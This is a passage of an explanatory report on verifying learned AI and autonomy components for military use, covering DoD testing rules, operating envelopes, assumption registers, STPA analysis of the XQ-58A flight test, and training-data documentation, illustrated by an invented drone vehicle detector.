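# Verifying learned AI and autonomy components for military use

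## Why a functional description is not enough

A learned component is a software module whose behaviour comes from training, on recorded data or in simulation, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Armed forces use such components to find vehicles in drone video, sort surveillance data and, in some cases, fly an aircraft. The Pentagon is building more than 300 artificial intelligence (AI) projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). This news report covers a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

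Before a force fields a learned component, someone has to establish what it does and where it works. Engineers usually start from a functional description, which states what a module does and what its inputs and outputs are. For a learned component, that description can be accurate and still omit the conditions in which the function holds.

Two US Department of Defense documents cover most of this topic. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures that the whole department must follow in the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers non-binding advice on earlier testing, mainly to independent government test teams.

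The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which the training examples carry correct answers, as when a vehicle detector is trained on labelled images. It leaves out generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a task such as flying by trial and reward, until test procedures for them mature. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the renamed Department of War's list, showed no change to the manual in July 2026. Programmes may still be able to avoid parts of it. War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* describes a Pentagon board that can waive testing requirements not imposed by statute.

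### Rules and parameters

A programmer might write a rule that makes a drone turn back if it comes within 100 metres of the edge of its permitted area. A tester can read the rule, work out what should happen at 99 metres and at 101, and check both. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes even elaborate rule-based AI as "just software" for a tester, because standard software test methods apply to it.

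Nobody knows how to write a comparable rule for "vehicle, as it appears from the air". Developers instead collect images, mark the vehicles in them, and run a training procedure that adjusts a model until its outputs match the marks. Write x for an image, y for the correct answer, θ for the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and f(x, θ) for the model's output. With n training images, a typical procedure searches for values of θ that make this quantity small:

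average error = (1/n) × [error(f(x₁, θ), y₁) + … + error(f(xₙ, θ), yₙ)]

The sum includes only the n training images. If none of them shows snow, training never corrects the model's output on snow, and the model's behavior there depends on parameters chosen for other scenes. The model may still do well on snow, but training does not guarantee it. A tester cannot find out by inspecting θ either, because computer-vision models may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and the Department of Defense notes that these generally have no straightforward interpretation in terms of the problem's inputs and outputs.

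### From sensor to action

Autonomy and AI are different, though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine. AI is one means of carrying out that task, and machine learning is one kind of AI. An autonomous system may therefore contain several learned components or none.

Engineers often describe an autonomous system with the observe-orient-decide-act loop, a model from military decision-making. Sensors observe, software interprets the signals and chooses a response, and motors or control surfaces act. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook uses a self-driving ground vehicle as an example. A learned component might process the camera video, a planner made of complex hand-written rules might choose the route, and another AI component might combine the two outputs into braking and steering.

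Delay, noise or poor calibration in one part of the loop can cause errors that grow as they pass through later parts. Software built on a wrong assumption about the hardware can also conflict with the rest of the system. A good test score for an AI component alone is therefore only partial evidence that it will work in the full system. The guidebook compares such a component to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem before installation and continue to test during the whole aircraft's flight programme.

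### An invented detector and three open questions

The example that follows is invented. A small surveillance drone flies a search pattern without a pilot. A learned detector searches the camera's images for vehicles. When it reports one, a hand-written planner turns the drone to circle the spot, and an operator on the ground receives the picture. The detector's functional description has three lines:

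- Function: finds vehicles in video from the drone's camera.
- Input: colour images, one at a time.
- Output: a box around each vehicle, with a confidence score between 0 and 1.

The invented developers built the detector for temperate terrain without snow, by day and at dusk, in two altitude bands (low and high), with one camera model. The three lines mention none of this, and they leave three questions open:

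1. What did the developers assume?
2. What data did they use?
3. What happens outside the conditions that somebody tested?

A development assumption is anything the developers took to be true of the sensor, the platform, the surroundings, the enemy or the operator. In the invented case, they may have assumed that the lens is clean, that the drone flies level, that vehicles stand in the open without netting, and that the operator looks at every box before acting on it. They may not have noticed they were making some of these assumptions. If every test vehicle stood in the open, for example, nobody may have thought about netting.

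The data matter because a model can get the right answer for a poor reason. Suppose that most of the invented training images came from one exercise area in summer, with the vehicles parked on dirt tracks. A detector whose parameters respond partly to the tracks would have a low average error on those images but do worse on a vehicle in a meadow. The Department of Defense gives a similar hypothetical case, in which an autonomous vehicle's vision component triggers a stop at a certain shade of red, whatever the object's shape. That component would appear to work correctly on a test route where the only red objects are stop signs.

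The detector still produces an output outside the tested conditions. Over snow, it might miss vehicles, draw boxes around rocks, or work well. Misses are a particular problem because a missed vehicle and an empty field both produce an image without boxes, so the operator cannot tell them apart. The planner reacts only to boxes, so it keeps the drone on its search pattern.

The developers should add a fourth line to the description, listing the terrain, the light, the altitudes and the camera. But that line would be the developers' own claim about the detector, and a reader would still want to know what evidence supports it.

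### What the code leaves out

Access to the source code does not supply what a functional description leaves out. Suppose two versions of the invented detector have identical code, but one was trained only on summer images and the other on summer and winter images. A line-by-line comparison of the programs would find no difference, yet the detectors may behave quite differently over snow. The Department of Defense makes the general point about "black box" components, meaning components whose outputs come without visible reasons. Direct evaluation of the algorithm can be impossible, because the exact patterns the model uses depend on its training data as well as on the design objectives and the code.

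The code and the data together are still not quite enough, because training usually involves some randomness. The Department of Defense cautions in its manual that several training runs on the same inputs may produce different models. A tester therefore needs the particular trained model that will fly.

Code coverage, a familiar measure of how much of a program's source code runs during a test, can also mislead here. A handful of summer images might run every line of the invented detector's code, since a snowy image would pass through the same lines. The guidebook therefore distinguishes code coverage from coverage in the tester's sense, which is the range of conditions and combinations of conditions that the tests include.

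Code review is still useful. It can catch, for instance, a preprocessing step that swaps the red and blue channels in flight but not in training. The contrast with ordinary software is also not absolute, since large hand-written programs can be nearly impossible to analyse completely, as the Department of Defense acknowledges. But a patient reviewer might find a wrong rule by reading the code, and could not find the missing snow that way, because it is a gap in a dataset.

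### Verification, validation and assurance

Verification is checking whether a component or system meets its written specification. Validation is checking whether the finished system does the job its users need, in the place where they need it. Assurance is justified confidence that the system is fit for a stated use. Developers and testers can set out the grounds for that confidence in a structured argument called an assurance case. The term "validation data" refers to examples that developers use to tune a model during development, which is unrelated to validation as defined here.

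Verification and validation roughly match the traditional division of military testing into developmental and operational testing. Developmental testing verifies that a system meets its technical specifications, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a study for the US Air Force. Operational testing measures whether representative personnel can accomplish a mission with the system in its planned environment.

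A component can meet its specification and still be unfit for its task. Suppose the specification requires a drone's detector to find 90 per cent of vehicles by day from the low band, and the detector finds 93 per cent but also draws forty false boxes an hour. It meets the specification, which sets no limit on false boxes, but the drone will drain its battery circling objects such as hay bales, and the operator will stop looking at the boxes.

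### Claimed, tested and met

The declared envelope is the range of conditions in which the developer claims the component works. The tested envelope is the range for which test evidence exists. The conditions the component encounters in use may fall outside both.

The invented detector's declared envelope covers two kinds of light and two altitude bands, which make four combinations. Suppose the developers flight-tested it by day in both bands and at dusk in the low band, then ran out of time. The tested envelope would contain only three combinations, and a user who reads only the claim would not know that the detector's performance at dusk in the high band is inferred rather than tested.

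Real operating envelopes have far more dimensions. The Department of Defense lists weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy action and friendly forces among the factors, and estimates that the possible conditions and scenarios could easily number in the billions or trillions. Testers can only sample from these. The companion volume on AI-enabled systems adds that small changes in the input can alter a model's output, so a good result at one test point is weaker evidence about nearby points than an engineer would like.

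Use then drifts away from the plan, often for good reasons. The GBU-12 laser-guided bomb was designed for static targets such as buildings, but operators later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles, according to the guidebook. Human crews could adapt their technique, but an autonomous aircraft that navigates by GPS and was designed for surveillance in a low-intensity conflict has no crew on board to adapt when a stronger enemy jams the signal. The National Academies call it a certainty that deployed models will encounter operational conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. In the invented case, an early snowfall and a commander's need to know what is on the road are enough to bring this about.

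### Who needs what from whom

No one person knows everything about a learned component. The developer knows the data but may not know the mission, and a tester who knows the mission may never have seen the data.

| Role | Work | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Builds and trains the component | The intended use and conditions, from the programme manager; failures and the conditions in which they occurred, from the testers |
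| Programme manager | Runs the purchase and the contract | Datasets, trained models and the rights to use them, from the developer; a list of the access to write into the contract, from the testers |
| Developmental tester | Looks for faults during development and checks the specification | Assumptions, data records and early versions, from the developer; requirements that a test can settle, from the programme manager |
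| Operational tester | Judges whether real users can do the mission with the system | Training data and model specifications, through the programme manager; earlier test results, from the developmental tester |
| Approving official | Decides whether the force may field the system | The declared and tested envelopes, the known failures and a plan for monitoring, from all of them |

Two of these exchanges cause particular trouble. Developers may call key data proprietary and refuse to share them with government evaluators, a risk that the Department of Defense lists among its data challenges. Under the manual, the programme manager must make sure that operational testers have access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. This is much easier to arrange before the contract is signed, so the testers also help to shape its terms. The operational testers must also withhold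 an independent test set from the developer, so that nobody can tune the component to it.

The approving official depends on everyone else's records. A weapon that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator needs approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. That policy may be changing, since a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. The invented drone carries no weapon and falls outside the policy, but whoever approves it needs the same facts as those officials.

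The GAO's review suggests that those facts do not always reach the people in charge. It surveyed 10 officials building 10 military AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in an operational environment, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, KJZZ reported. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to estimate a rate for the whole department, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, an official who does not know whether anyone will monitor a project cannot tell an approver how anyone would notice that the drone had flown into snow.

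## Recording the assumptions and the operating envelope

A tester could not plan a flight from the hypothetical detector's functional description, even if it had a fourth line for terrain, light, altitudes and camera. That line would not specify when dusk ends, or whether "without snow" includes a field with old snow in the ditches. The Department of Defense reports the same problem with requirements for autonomous systems in general, which are often too broad or too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable.

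Engineers use the term operational design domain for the set of conditions in which a system, or one part of it, should work. The idea comes from the car industry. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023) adapted it to aircraft in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, as groundwork for a civil aviation standard. They distinguish it from the operational domain, which covers every foreseeable condition in which the whole product must do its job. Designers assign some or all of the operational domain to each subsystem, and eventually to a single trained model. A declared envelope is a developer's written description of a learned component's design domain, together with the claim that the component works there.

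### From the mission to a set of ranges

The work starts with the mission, because a developer who starts from the available data will tend to describe the data. Suppose the example drone must watch the roads of a hill district from March to November, but snow still lies there in March and the detector's envelope does not include snow. Recording this gap before anyone flies lets the programme manager choose between collecting snowy images and grounding the drone until April.

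Next comes a list of everything that could change the component's behaviour. Kaakai and colleagues sort the parameters into three groups:

- environmental parameters, such as temperature, rain, dust and brightness
- operational parameters, such as altitude, speed and pitch angle
- system health parameters, which state whether the system must also cope with wear, a failed sensor or a damaged control surface

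Their examples are civil and include no enemy, so a military developer has to add one. Each factor then gets a range in units that a tester can measure. For the invented detector the result might look like this:

| Factor | Declared range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Visibility above 5 km, no rain | Rain, fog, falling snow |
| Light | Full day until the sun is 6 degrees below the horizon | Night |
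| Terrain | Farmland, grassland and open woodland without snow | Towns, desert, any snow cover |
| Clutter | Up to 20 vehicle-sized objects in an image | Scrapyards, container depots |
| Sensor | One camera model with a clean lens | Other cameras; dirt or water on the lens |
| Platform | 100 to 200 m (low band) and 200 to 400 m (high band); camera up to 56 degrees from vertical | Other heights, flatter views |
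| Enemy action | None | Netting, decoys, smoke, jamming |
| Operator | One person watching one drone | One person watching several drones |
| Upstream software | Version 4 of the camera software, uncompressed colour images | Any other version or format |

The right-hand column mostly negates the middle one, but it is useful because people who plan missions often assume that any condition left unmentioned is allowed. Listing "smoke" there prevents that assumption. The entry means that the developer makes no claim about the detector in smoke, not that the detector fails there, and a tester may still want to find out what happens.

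A trained model can also have a smaller operating envelope than the software around it. Kaakai and colleagues work through an aircraft take-off function with two parameters, altitude and Mach number (airspeed divided by the local speed of sound). The component that contains the model has to work from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The designers have too little training data on take-offs below sea level, so they restrict the model to sea level and above. Another part of the component must then handle airports below sea level, by filtering those inputs or passing them to another function. Unless the developers record the two envelopes separately, nobody will be responsible for the inputs that the component must handle but the model can't.

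In the same example, the specification stops at Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft can exceed that during take-off. Either the designers meant to exclude cargo aircraft, or they missed a requirement that will turn up in service and the limit should be nearer Mach 0.5. The record should give the reason for each limit as well as its value, so that readers can tell which applies.

### Ranges that depend on one another

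A table of separate ranges describes a box, and every combination inside the box appears to be allowed. Real conditions rarely fill it.

Take the invented drone's camera. During the search it points straight down. When the detector reports a vehicle, the planner circles the spot at a radius of 150 m and the camera swivels to keep the vehicle in view, so the angle from vertical depends on the height:

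view angle = arctan(150 / height in metres)

From 100 m the angle is 56 degrees and the image shows mostly the vehicle's side. From 400 m it is 21 degrees and the image shows mostly the roof. The box also contains a 56-degree view from 400 m, but the planner never flies the 600 m radius circle needed to get it. A tester who samples the box evenly will therefore fly some tests for views that never occur. Next to the ranges, the record should state how the angle depends on altitude, as a formula if there is one and otherwise as a list of combinations to exclude.

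Correlation in the data does more harm, because it hides the absence of combinations that occur in flight. Suppose the invented developers have 1,000 training images. They took 500 from the low altitude band under overcast, on days when the cloud kept the drone down, and 500 from the high band in sunshine. The dataset looks balanced if they count each factor separately, since half the images are overcast and half were taken from the low band. But it contains no sunny images from the low band and no overcast images from the high band, even though the drone would ordinarily fly in the high band under a high layer of cloud.

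The error grows with the number of factors. If ten factors form five pairs, and only half of each pair's combinations can occur, the possible conditions fill (1/2)⁵ of the box, or about 3 per cent.

The take-off example also includes an impossible combination of values. Mach 0 and 15,000 feet are each within range, but an aircraft standing still at that altitude would need a runway there, and Kaakai and colleagues note that no such runway exists.

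### Sorting the data against the envelope

Once the envelope exists, developers can sort data points by their position in it. Kaakai and colleagues define six categories, which the invented drone can illustrate.

| Category | Meaning | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the envelope, with correct data | Noon, 150 m, dry farmland |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Noon, 400 m |
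| Corner case | Several parameters at their limits at once | The last minute of permitted dusk, 400 m |
| Outlier | Outside the envelope | A snow-covered road |
| Inlier | Inside the envelope only because of a data error | An image from 200 feet (61 m), logged as 200 m |
| Novelty | Inside every listed range, but different because the list lacks a parameter | Roads that reflect the sky after rain, when nobody listed wet ground |

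(The formal definition of a corner case asks for "at least one" parameter at an extreme, which would also take in the edge cases. The corners in the worked example have both parameters at an extreme, and the table follows that.)

Most of these categories lead to routine work. The model has to behave correctly on nominal points, edges and the corners that can occur, and developers have to keep outliers out of the training data. Inliers are harder to catch, since a value recorded in the wrong unit can still look plausible. Comparing the suspect value with an independent measurement may expose the error.

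Novelty is the hardest category. In the take-off example, the designers described the envelope by altitude and Mach number and left out air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number on a hot day. The model then receives an altitude and a Mach number that are both within limits, but produces a response suited to a different situation. A monitor that checks the inputs against the envelope will not detect the problem. Kaakai and colleagues point out that if the system could detect such a point in flight, the relevant quantity would already have been among the parameters. A check on the outputs may catch some of the consequences, but the main defence is to find the missing parameter during development, for example by asking what else differs between a hot airfield and a cold one.

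The paper offers little evidence that the scheme finds such parameters in practice. It leaves validation to agreement among standards committee members and to ongoing industry trials. When the paper was written, aviation standards did not yet have a process for checking that data cover an envelope.

### Expert-written and data-derived envelopes

So far the developer has written the envelope from knowledge of the mission and the machine. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from the German Aerospace Center that instead computes the envelope from recorded conditions.

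Each record is a point x with one number per factor, such as altitude or sun angle, and someone has marked it as inside or outside the intended conditions. Around each inside point xᵢ the method places a bell-shaped function, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ × sum over all factors k of [(xₖ − xᵢₖ) / sᵢₖ]²)

The length sᵢₖ sets how far the influence of the point reaches along factor k, and the method chooses it from the spacing of the neighbouring points. A new condition one such length away in a single factor scores 0.61, and one that is two lengths away scores 0.14. The method then combines the scores from all N points:

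α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

If two nearby points contribute 0.5 and 0.4 and the others almost nothing, the total is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The condition counts as inside the envelope if the total reaches a threshold. Developers decide what share of inside conditions they will tolerate excluding by mistake, then set the threshold using inside records they held back. If a point marked as outside still scores too high, the method repeatedly narrows whichever bell contributes most until the score is low enough.

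Defining the envelope from data captures the dependencies between parameters. Christensen and colleagues argue that experts can often state the range of a single parameter, but that the connections between parameters are almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something like the weather. Simpler boundaries around the data, such as a convex hull (the shape a tight elastic sheet would take around the points), can enclose regions where no real condition lies. The invented drone's circling views lie along a curve of height against angle, and a convex hull would include the empty space inside the bend.

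A data-derived envelope depends on which conditions people flew in, measured and marked as intended. If nobody logged wet ground, no computation can make it a parameter, so novel conditions remain a problem. Peacetime records contain little enemy action, and the method cannot distinguish a condition that never occurs from one that has not occurred yet. It also works on continuous numbers, which suit altitude better than the presence of camouflage netting. A point inside the envelope is only close to conditions that someone marked as intended, and the detector may still miss every vehicle there.

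Experts can write an operating envelope before any data exist, so it can guide data collection. They can include jamming based on intelligence reports alone. They can also give a reason for each limit, which testers can dispute. However, experts can omit relevant conditions, such as air temperature, or set ranges based on a preference for round numbers.

For a military component, the expert-written envelope should be the claim, because the enemy is part of the mission but largely absent from the data. The envelope computed from the data is more useful as a check on that claim. If the experts include a region that the data don't cover, the developers need to either collect more data or justify including it. If the data extend beyond the experts' limits, the drone has been flying in conditions outside the claim.

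### The assumptions register

An operating envelope records conditions, but many assumptions concern other things, such as how the operator will behave or what another team's software does. An assumptions register lists these in a table and names a person to check each one. The Department of Defense gives similar advice to test teams, recommending that they formalise assumptions and deployment conditions, and write down acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment.

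Six rows for the invented detector might read as follows.

| Assumption | Source | Who can check it | How | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles stand in the open | Every training image shows them so | Intelligence staff, operational tester | Study the enemy's habits; fly over netted vehicles | The detector misses vehicles and the operator gets no sign of it |
| The camera looks straight down | Footage from search patterns | Planner team | Compute the view angle from the circling radius and height | Scores from the search do not apply while the drone circles |
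| The lens is clean | Laboratory practice | Maintenance crew | Inspect lenses after flights from dirt strips | Performance falls slowly and nobody knows why |
| The operator looks at every box | Mission concept | Operational tester | Watch operators work at a realistic rate of false boxes | False boxes enter the commander's picture as vehicles |
| Images arrive uncompressed | Interface document, two versions old | Camera software team | Compare pixels from the aircraft with pixels from the test bench | Bench scores do not carry over to the aircraft |
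| Images in use will resemble the test images | Nobody wrote it down; it follows from relying on the test score | Independent tester | Compare new images from the mission area with the dataset | The score overstates performance in the field |

The last row applies to almost every learned component. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that relying on test-set accuracy can lead to overconfidence, because it means assuming that most future data will resemble past data. They single out government systems in contested environments, where an opponent has a strong incentive to make future data different.

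A false assumption about the platform can destroy an aircraft. General Atomics lost a YFQ-42A, an uncrewed jet in development for the US Air Force, shortly after take-off on 6 April 2026. According to AVweb's *YFQ-42A Back In Flight Test Program*, the cause was an autopilot calculation involving the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. The article does not mention a learned component, but a register would include the same assumption for learned or conventional software, namely that the autopilot's weight and balance figures match the aircraft on the runway.

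Two of the six rows concern facts that one team knows and another team needs. The planner team has always known that the drone circles at 150 m, but the detector team has never asked about this because its footage came from search patterns. The combined system can fail even when each team's documents are correct, so the "who can check it" column should name someone outside the team that made the assumption, wherever such a person exists.

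### Finding the assumptions nobody wrote down

A register can include only what someone has noticed. Eisen argues in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis as a Practical Tool* that flight testers usually look for hazards by brainstorming and other fragmentary methods, which can leave critical gaps. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses a fixed procedure instead. It treats safety as a control problem, because an accident can happen even when every part works if a human or software controller gives the wrong command for the situation.

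Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, divide the work into four steps. Applied to the invented drone, they run like this:

1. **Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is any outcome that someone with a stake in the system wants to avoid, including a failed mission. Here the loss is a convoy that passes unseen, and the hazard that leads to it is a drone that flies on with a vehicle in view.
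2. **Draw the control structure.** The operator commands the planner, which commands the autopilot. Video and the detector's boxes flow back the other way.
3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** For every command, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to keep it up for too long or too short a time. The planner's command "circle" is unsafe if it is missing when a vehicle is in view, and also if it comes when the object is a hay bale.
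4. **Write loss scenarios.** The analysts ask why a controller would act that way, given the information it had. The planner might omit the command because the detector drew no box, and the detector drew none because the vehicle stood under netting.

Analysts find the unstated assumption in the fourth step, as the reason a sensible controller did the wrong thing, but they can also find it earlier. McCafferty and Bumgardner's *An Assessment of STPA as Applied to the Scaled Flight Demonstrator* describes an analysis of a remotely piloted 1:8.5 scale model of an Airbus A320. While drawing the control structure, the team mistook a box labelled "Datalink Management Unit" for a controller, until the design engineers explained that it was an ethernet switch. Many of the team's other assumptions about the aircraft also turned out to be wrong. The team analysed 33 control actions and identified 73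 ways in which they could be unsafe.

*STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* (Bowers and Thomas, 2024) uses an imagined uncrewed aircraft to teach how two reasonable assumptions can combine to cause a crash. The aircraft aborts its landing with too little fuel left for another attempt. Its software has no measurement of the wind at the landing site, so it measures sideslip, the angle at which the air meets the aircraft from the side, higher up and treats a large value as a strong crosswind on the ground. In a strong crosswind, it aborts at once, whatever the fuel state. The remote operator has a report from the ground that the crosswind is acceptable and expects the aircraft to land, so does not order a forced landing. Asking for another landing only brings another abort. Everyone would have accepted "aborts when the crosswind is too high" as a functional description of the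 landing software.

### The XQ-58A flight test

The best-documented military use of the method involved the XQ-58A, a jet-powered drone. In July 2023, machine-learning agents flew it for three hours at Eglin in Florida. The agents had learned to command roll rate, vertical acceleration and throttle through reinforcement learning in simulation. According to Bowers and Thomas, separate programmes had developed the aircraft and the agents before the two were combined.

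The test team relied on safety measures around the agents. Limiters on the aircraft clipped each command to a set range, and an automatic trip switched the agent off if it exceeded set speeds or altitudes. The agents were also trained to stay within limits and could disable themselves, and a remote pilot could take over at any moment. Before the flight, analysts applied STPA in three sessions of four, five and two days, with training included in the first two. They treated the agent as a black box that could do anything at any time, and asked whether the surrounding measures would be enough.

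They found gaps in the measures. The limiters checked each command separately, so they would let through a dangerous combination of individually acceptable commands. This is the same error as using separate ranges, here in flight hardware. The limiters also kept no history, so they could not stop side-to-side swings that grew over time. The automatic trip's limits were hard to change, so testing it required flying to the real limits. The remote pilot had no direct sign of what the agent was doing, and the display could read "autonomy mode" when the agent was not in control.

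The Department of Defense, citing a 2023 paper by Bowers and Thomas, counts 50 additional safety-critical issues and 49 resulting changes to the flight test procedures. The team found these issues after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews were complete. Bowers and Thomas give no totals in their 2024 presentation, which describes the three problems above and calls the safety arrangements "effective but imperfect". The Air Force Research Laboratory is more confident, writing in *AFRL AI agents successfully pilot XQ-58A Valkyrie uncrewed jet aircraft* that the flight "proved out a multi-layer safety framework". One sortie without an accident is weak evidence for that claim, because the limiters' weakness matters only if an agent issues a bad combination.

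The 50 issues are good evidence that the earlier reviews had missed a lot, but weaker evidence for STPA in particular, because no second team spent eleven days on the same aircraft using another method. Any group of experts working together for that long might have found some of the issues. Thomas also co-wrote the handbook. According to the guidebook, results vary widely with the skill of the people involved, and the method does not itself give the probability or severity of a risk. *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* (Thomas, 2025) explains that in civil aviation, the guidance document AIR6913 introduces STPA as a supplement to the established safety assessment.

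The XQ-58A team made its findings after the design was fixed, so most of the remedies were extra procedures, which Bowers and Thomas describe as heavy-handed. They recommend doing the analysis during design, when a developer could still build a better limiter.

An early analysis will produce a long list of results, and somebody has to rank them. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), which covers electric aircraft that take off vertically, identified 317 unsafe control actions. The analysts followed up only the 110 with the highest priority, and still found 377 causal factors and 432 requirements, which they cut to 124. For the invented drone, the last column of the register offers a simple way to rank the rows. The row on netting should come near the top because a miss happens without warning, while the row on compressed images can wait for an afternoon of bench testing.

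## Documenting the training data

The assumptions register for the invented detector records that the detector assumes vehicles stand in the open because every training image shows them that way. Somebody had to look through the images to find that out. A tester who receives only the trained model cannot do this, and neither can the developer's staff two years later if nobody recorded which images were used in training.

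A data card is a short document that holds this record. The Department of Defense's operational testing manual defines it as an explanation of the processes and reasoning behind a dataset, including its sources, collection and annotation methods and intended use. A model card accompanies a trained model and gives its intended use, its scores in various conditions and its limitations. The manual requires a programme's test strategy to include both. It doesn't prescribe a list of fields, so a card can meet the requirement and still omit something a tester needs.

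### A data card for the invented detector

This card describes the invented training set, which consists of the 1,000 images from the previous section and 200 altered copies.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Origin | The developer's own flights; no bought or public images |
| Dates and places | 900 photographs from one exercise area, 9 to 27 June 2025; 100 from a farm, 4 and 5 August 2025 |
| Sensor and processing chain | The drone's camera model, pointing straight down; camera software version 3; uncompressed files |
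| Conditions | 500 photographs from the low band under overcast, 500 from the high band in sunshine |
| Labelling rule | One box around the visible part of each vehicle; no box if more than half of it is hidden |
| Label errors | A second labeller checked 100 random photographs containing 250 vehicles; 10 vehicles had no box |
| Exclusions | 140 blurred photographs |
| Real and synthetic shares | 1,000 photographs (83 per cent); 200 dusk images, made by darkening photographs (17 per cent) |
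| Known gaps | No photographs at dusk; no slanted views; no netting; no sun in the low band or overcast in the high band |
| Version | 1.0, frozen on 1 September 2025; used to train detector 1.0 |
| Who could alter it | Two labellers and a data engineer before the freeze; the data engineer afterwards |

Several entries should make a tester ask questions, including the one for the 140 blurred photographs. Cappi, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)*, recommend removing outliers, but by that they mean data irrelevant to the operation. If the blur came from the drone banking into turns, it will also occur in service, and the developers have removed a condition that the detector has to handle. A tester could not discover this from a card that described the data only as "cleaned".

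Half of the photographs show sunlit ground with hard shadows, and darkening them to make dusk images leaves the shadows in place. The sun casts no hard shadows once it is below the horizon, so some of these images show lighting that does not occur at dusk.

The label check found that 10 of the 250 vehicles sampled (4 per cent) had no box. If the errors are independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 2 and 7 per cent. They may not be independent, since one labeller could have made all ten in one session. Missing boxes train the detector to treat some vehicles as background. If the same labellers also mark the test images, they may miss vehicles there too, and correct detections of those vehicles will be counted as false positives.

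The model card for detector 1.0 should name the dataset version and break the scores down by condition. A single average is much less useful to an approving official than an entry such as "The detector finds 93 per cent of vehicles by day from the low band, with forty false boxes an hour. It has not been measured at dusk from the high band."

### Relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance

A card describes the data a developer has, but someone also needs to decide what data the component requires, preferably before collection starts. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method in which developers derive data requirements from the component's safety requirements. The data requirements must address four properties. The table gives an invented requirement for each property and checks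 the invented dataset against it.

| Property | What it concerns | Requirement | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | How well the samples match the intended conditions | Every photograph comes from the drone's camera model, at 100 to 400 m, over terrain in the declared envelope | Met |
| Completeness | Whether the samples cover the range of conditions | At least 50 photographs for each combination of light (sun, overcast, dusk), altitude band (low, high) and view (vertical, slanted) | Not met: 2 of 12 combinations |
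| Accuracy | Whether samples and labels match the truth | In a random check, at most 2 per cent of vehicles lack a box | Not met: 4 per cent |
| Balance | How the samples are distributed | No site supplies more than half of the photographs | Not met: one site supplies 90 per cent |

Every photograph in the set is relevant, but ten of the twelve combinations have no photographs. The requirement specifies photographs because the darkened images would otherwise count and fill two of the empty combinations.

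Completeness gets harder to achieve with each added factor. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a road-sign recogniser with 43 classes of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. They accept that most practical systems will leave some combinations without data. The developer then has to list those combinations and explain why the system can do without them.

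Measured accuracy depends partly on how labellers settle disagreements. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which three specialists first labelled by majority vote and then by discussing each case until they settled it. The same model made 30 per cent fewer errors, in relative terms, against the second set of labels. For the drone, two labellers might disagree about whether a burnt-out truck is a vehicle, and the labelling rule on the card does not cover this case.

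A dataset with balanced classes can still be unbalanced in other ways. Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for predicting acute kidney failure, for which 93.6 per cent of the training data came from male patients. The right balance also depends on the purpose of the data. Cappi and colleagues allow training sets to over-represent difficult or critical situations, but they want data used to estimate operational performance to contain each condition in the proportion expected in use.

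The thresholds in the table, such as 50 photographs, are invented, and the York guidance doesn't supply real ones. It calls for a written report in which the developer justifies the requirements. Cappi and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to work out how many samples a model needs for a given precision, so a tester should expect some of these numbers to rest on judgement.

### The operational sensor chain

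An image reaches the detector through an acquisition chain, which consists of a lens, a sensor, processing software and often a compression step. Cappi and colleagues, a working group drawn mostly from French rail, aerospace and car companies, want the chain that collects the data to be "as close as possible" to the one in operation. They recommend validating the finished system on data from the actual operational chain. Where the two chains differ, developers have to identify the differences and estimate their effect.

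This rule is necessarily flexible because developers often start before the final aircraft exists. Hawkins and colleagues likewise allow data from a similar system if the developer records the compromise and explains why the data are still valid.

In the invented card, for example, the photographs came through camera software version 3, but the declared envelope specifies version 4. Suppose version 3 sharpened edges and version 4 does not. The developers could run the same raw frames through both versions and compare the boxes the detector draws on each set of images. This might take a day, but it is possible only if they kept the raw frames. Similarly, developers can lower an image's resolution to match a coarser operational camera, but they can't recover detail that the original camera never captured.

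### Recognising the field instead of the vehicle

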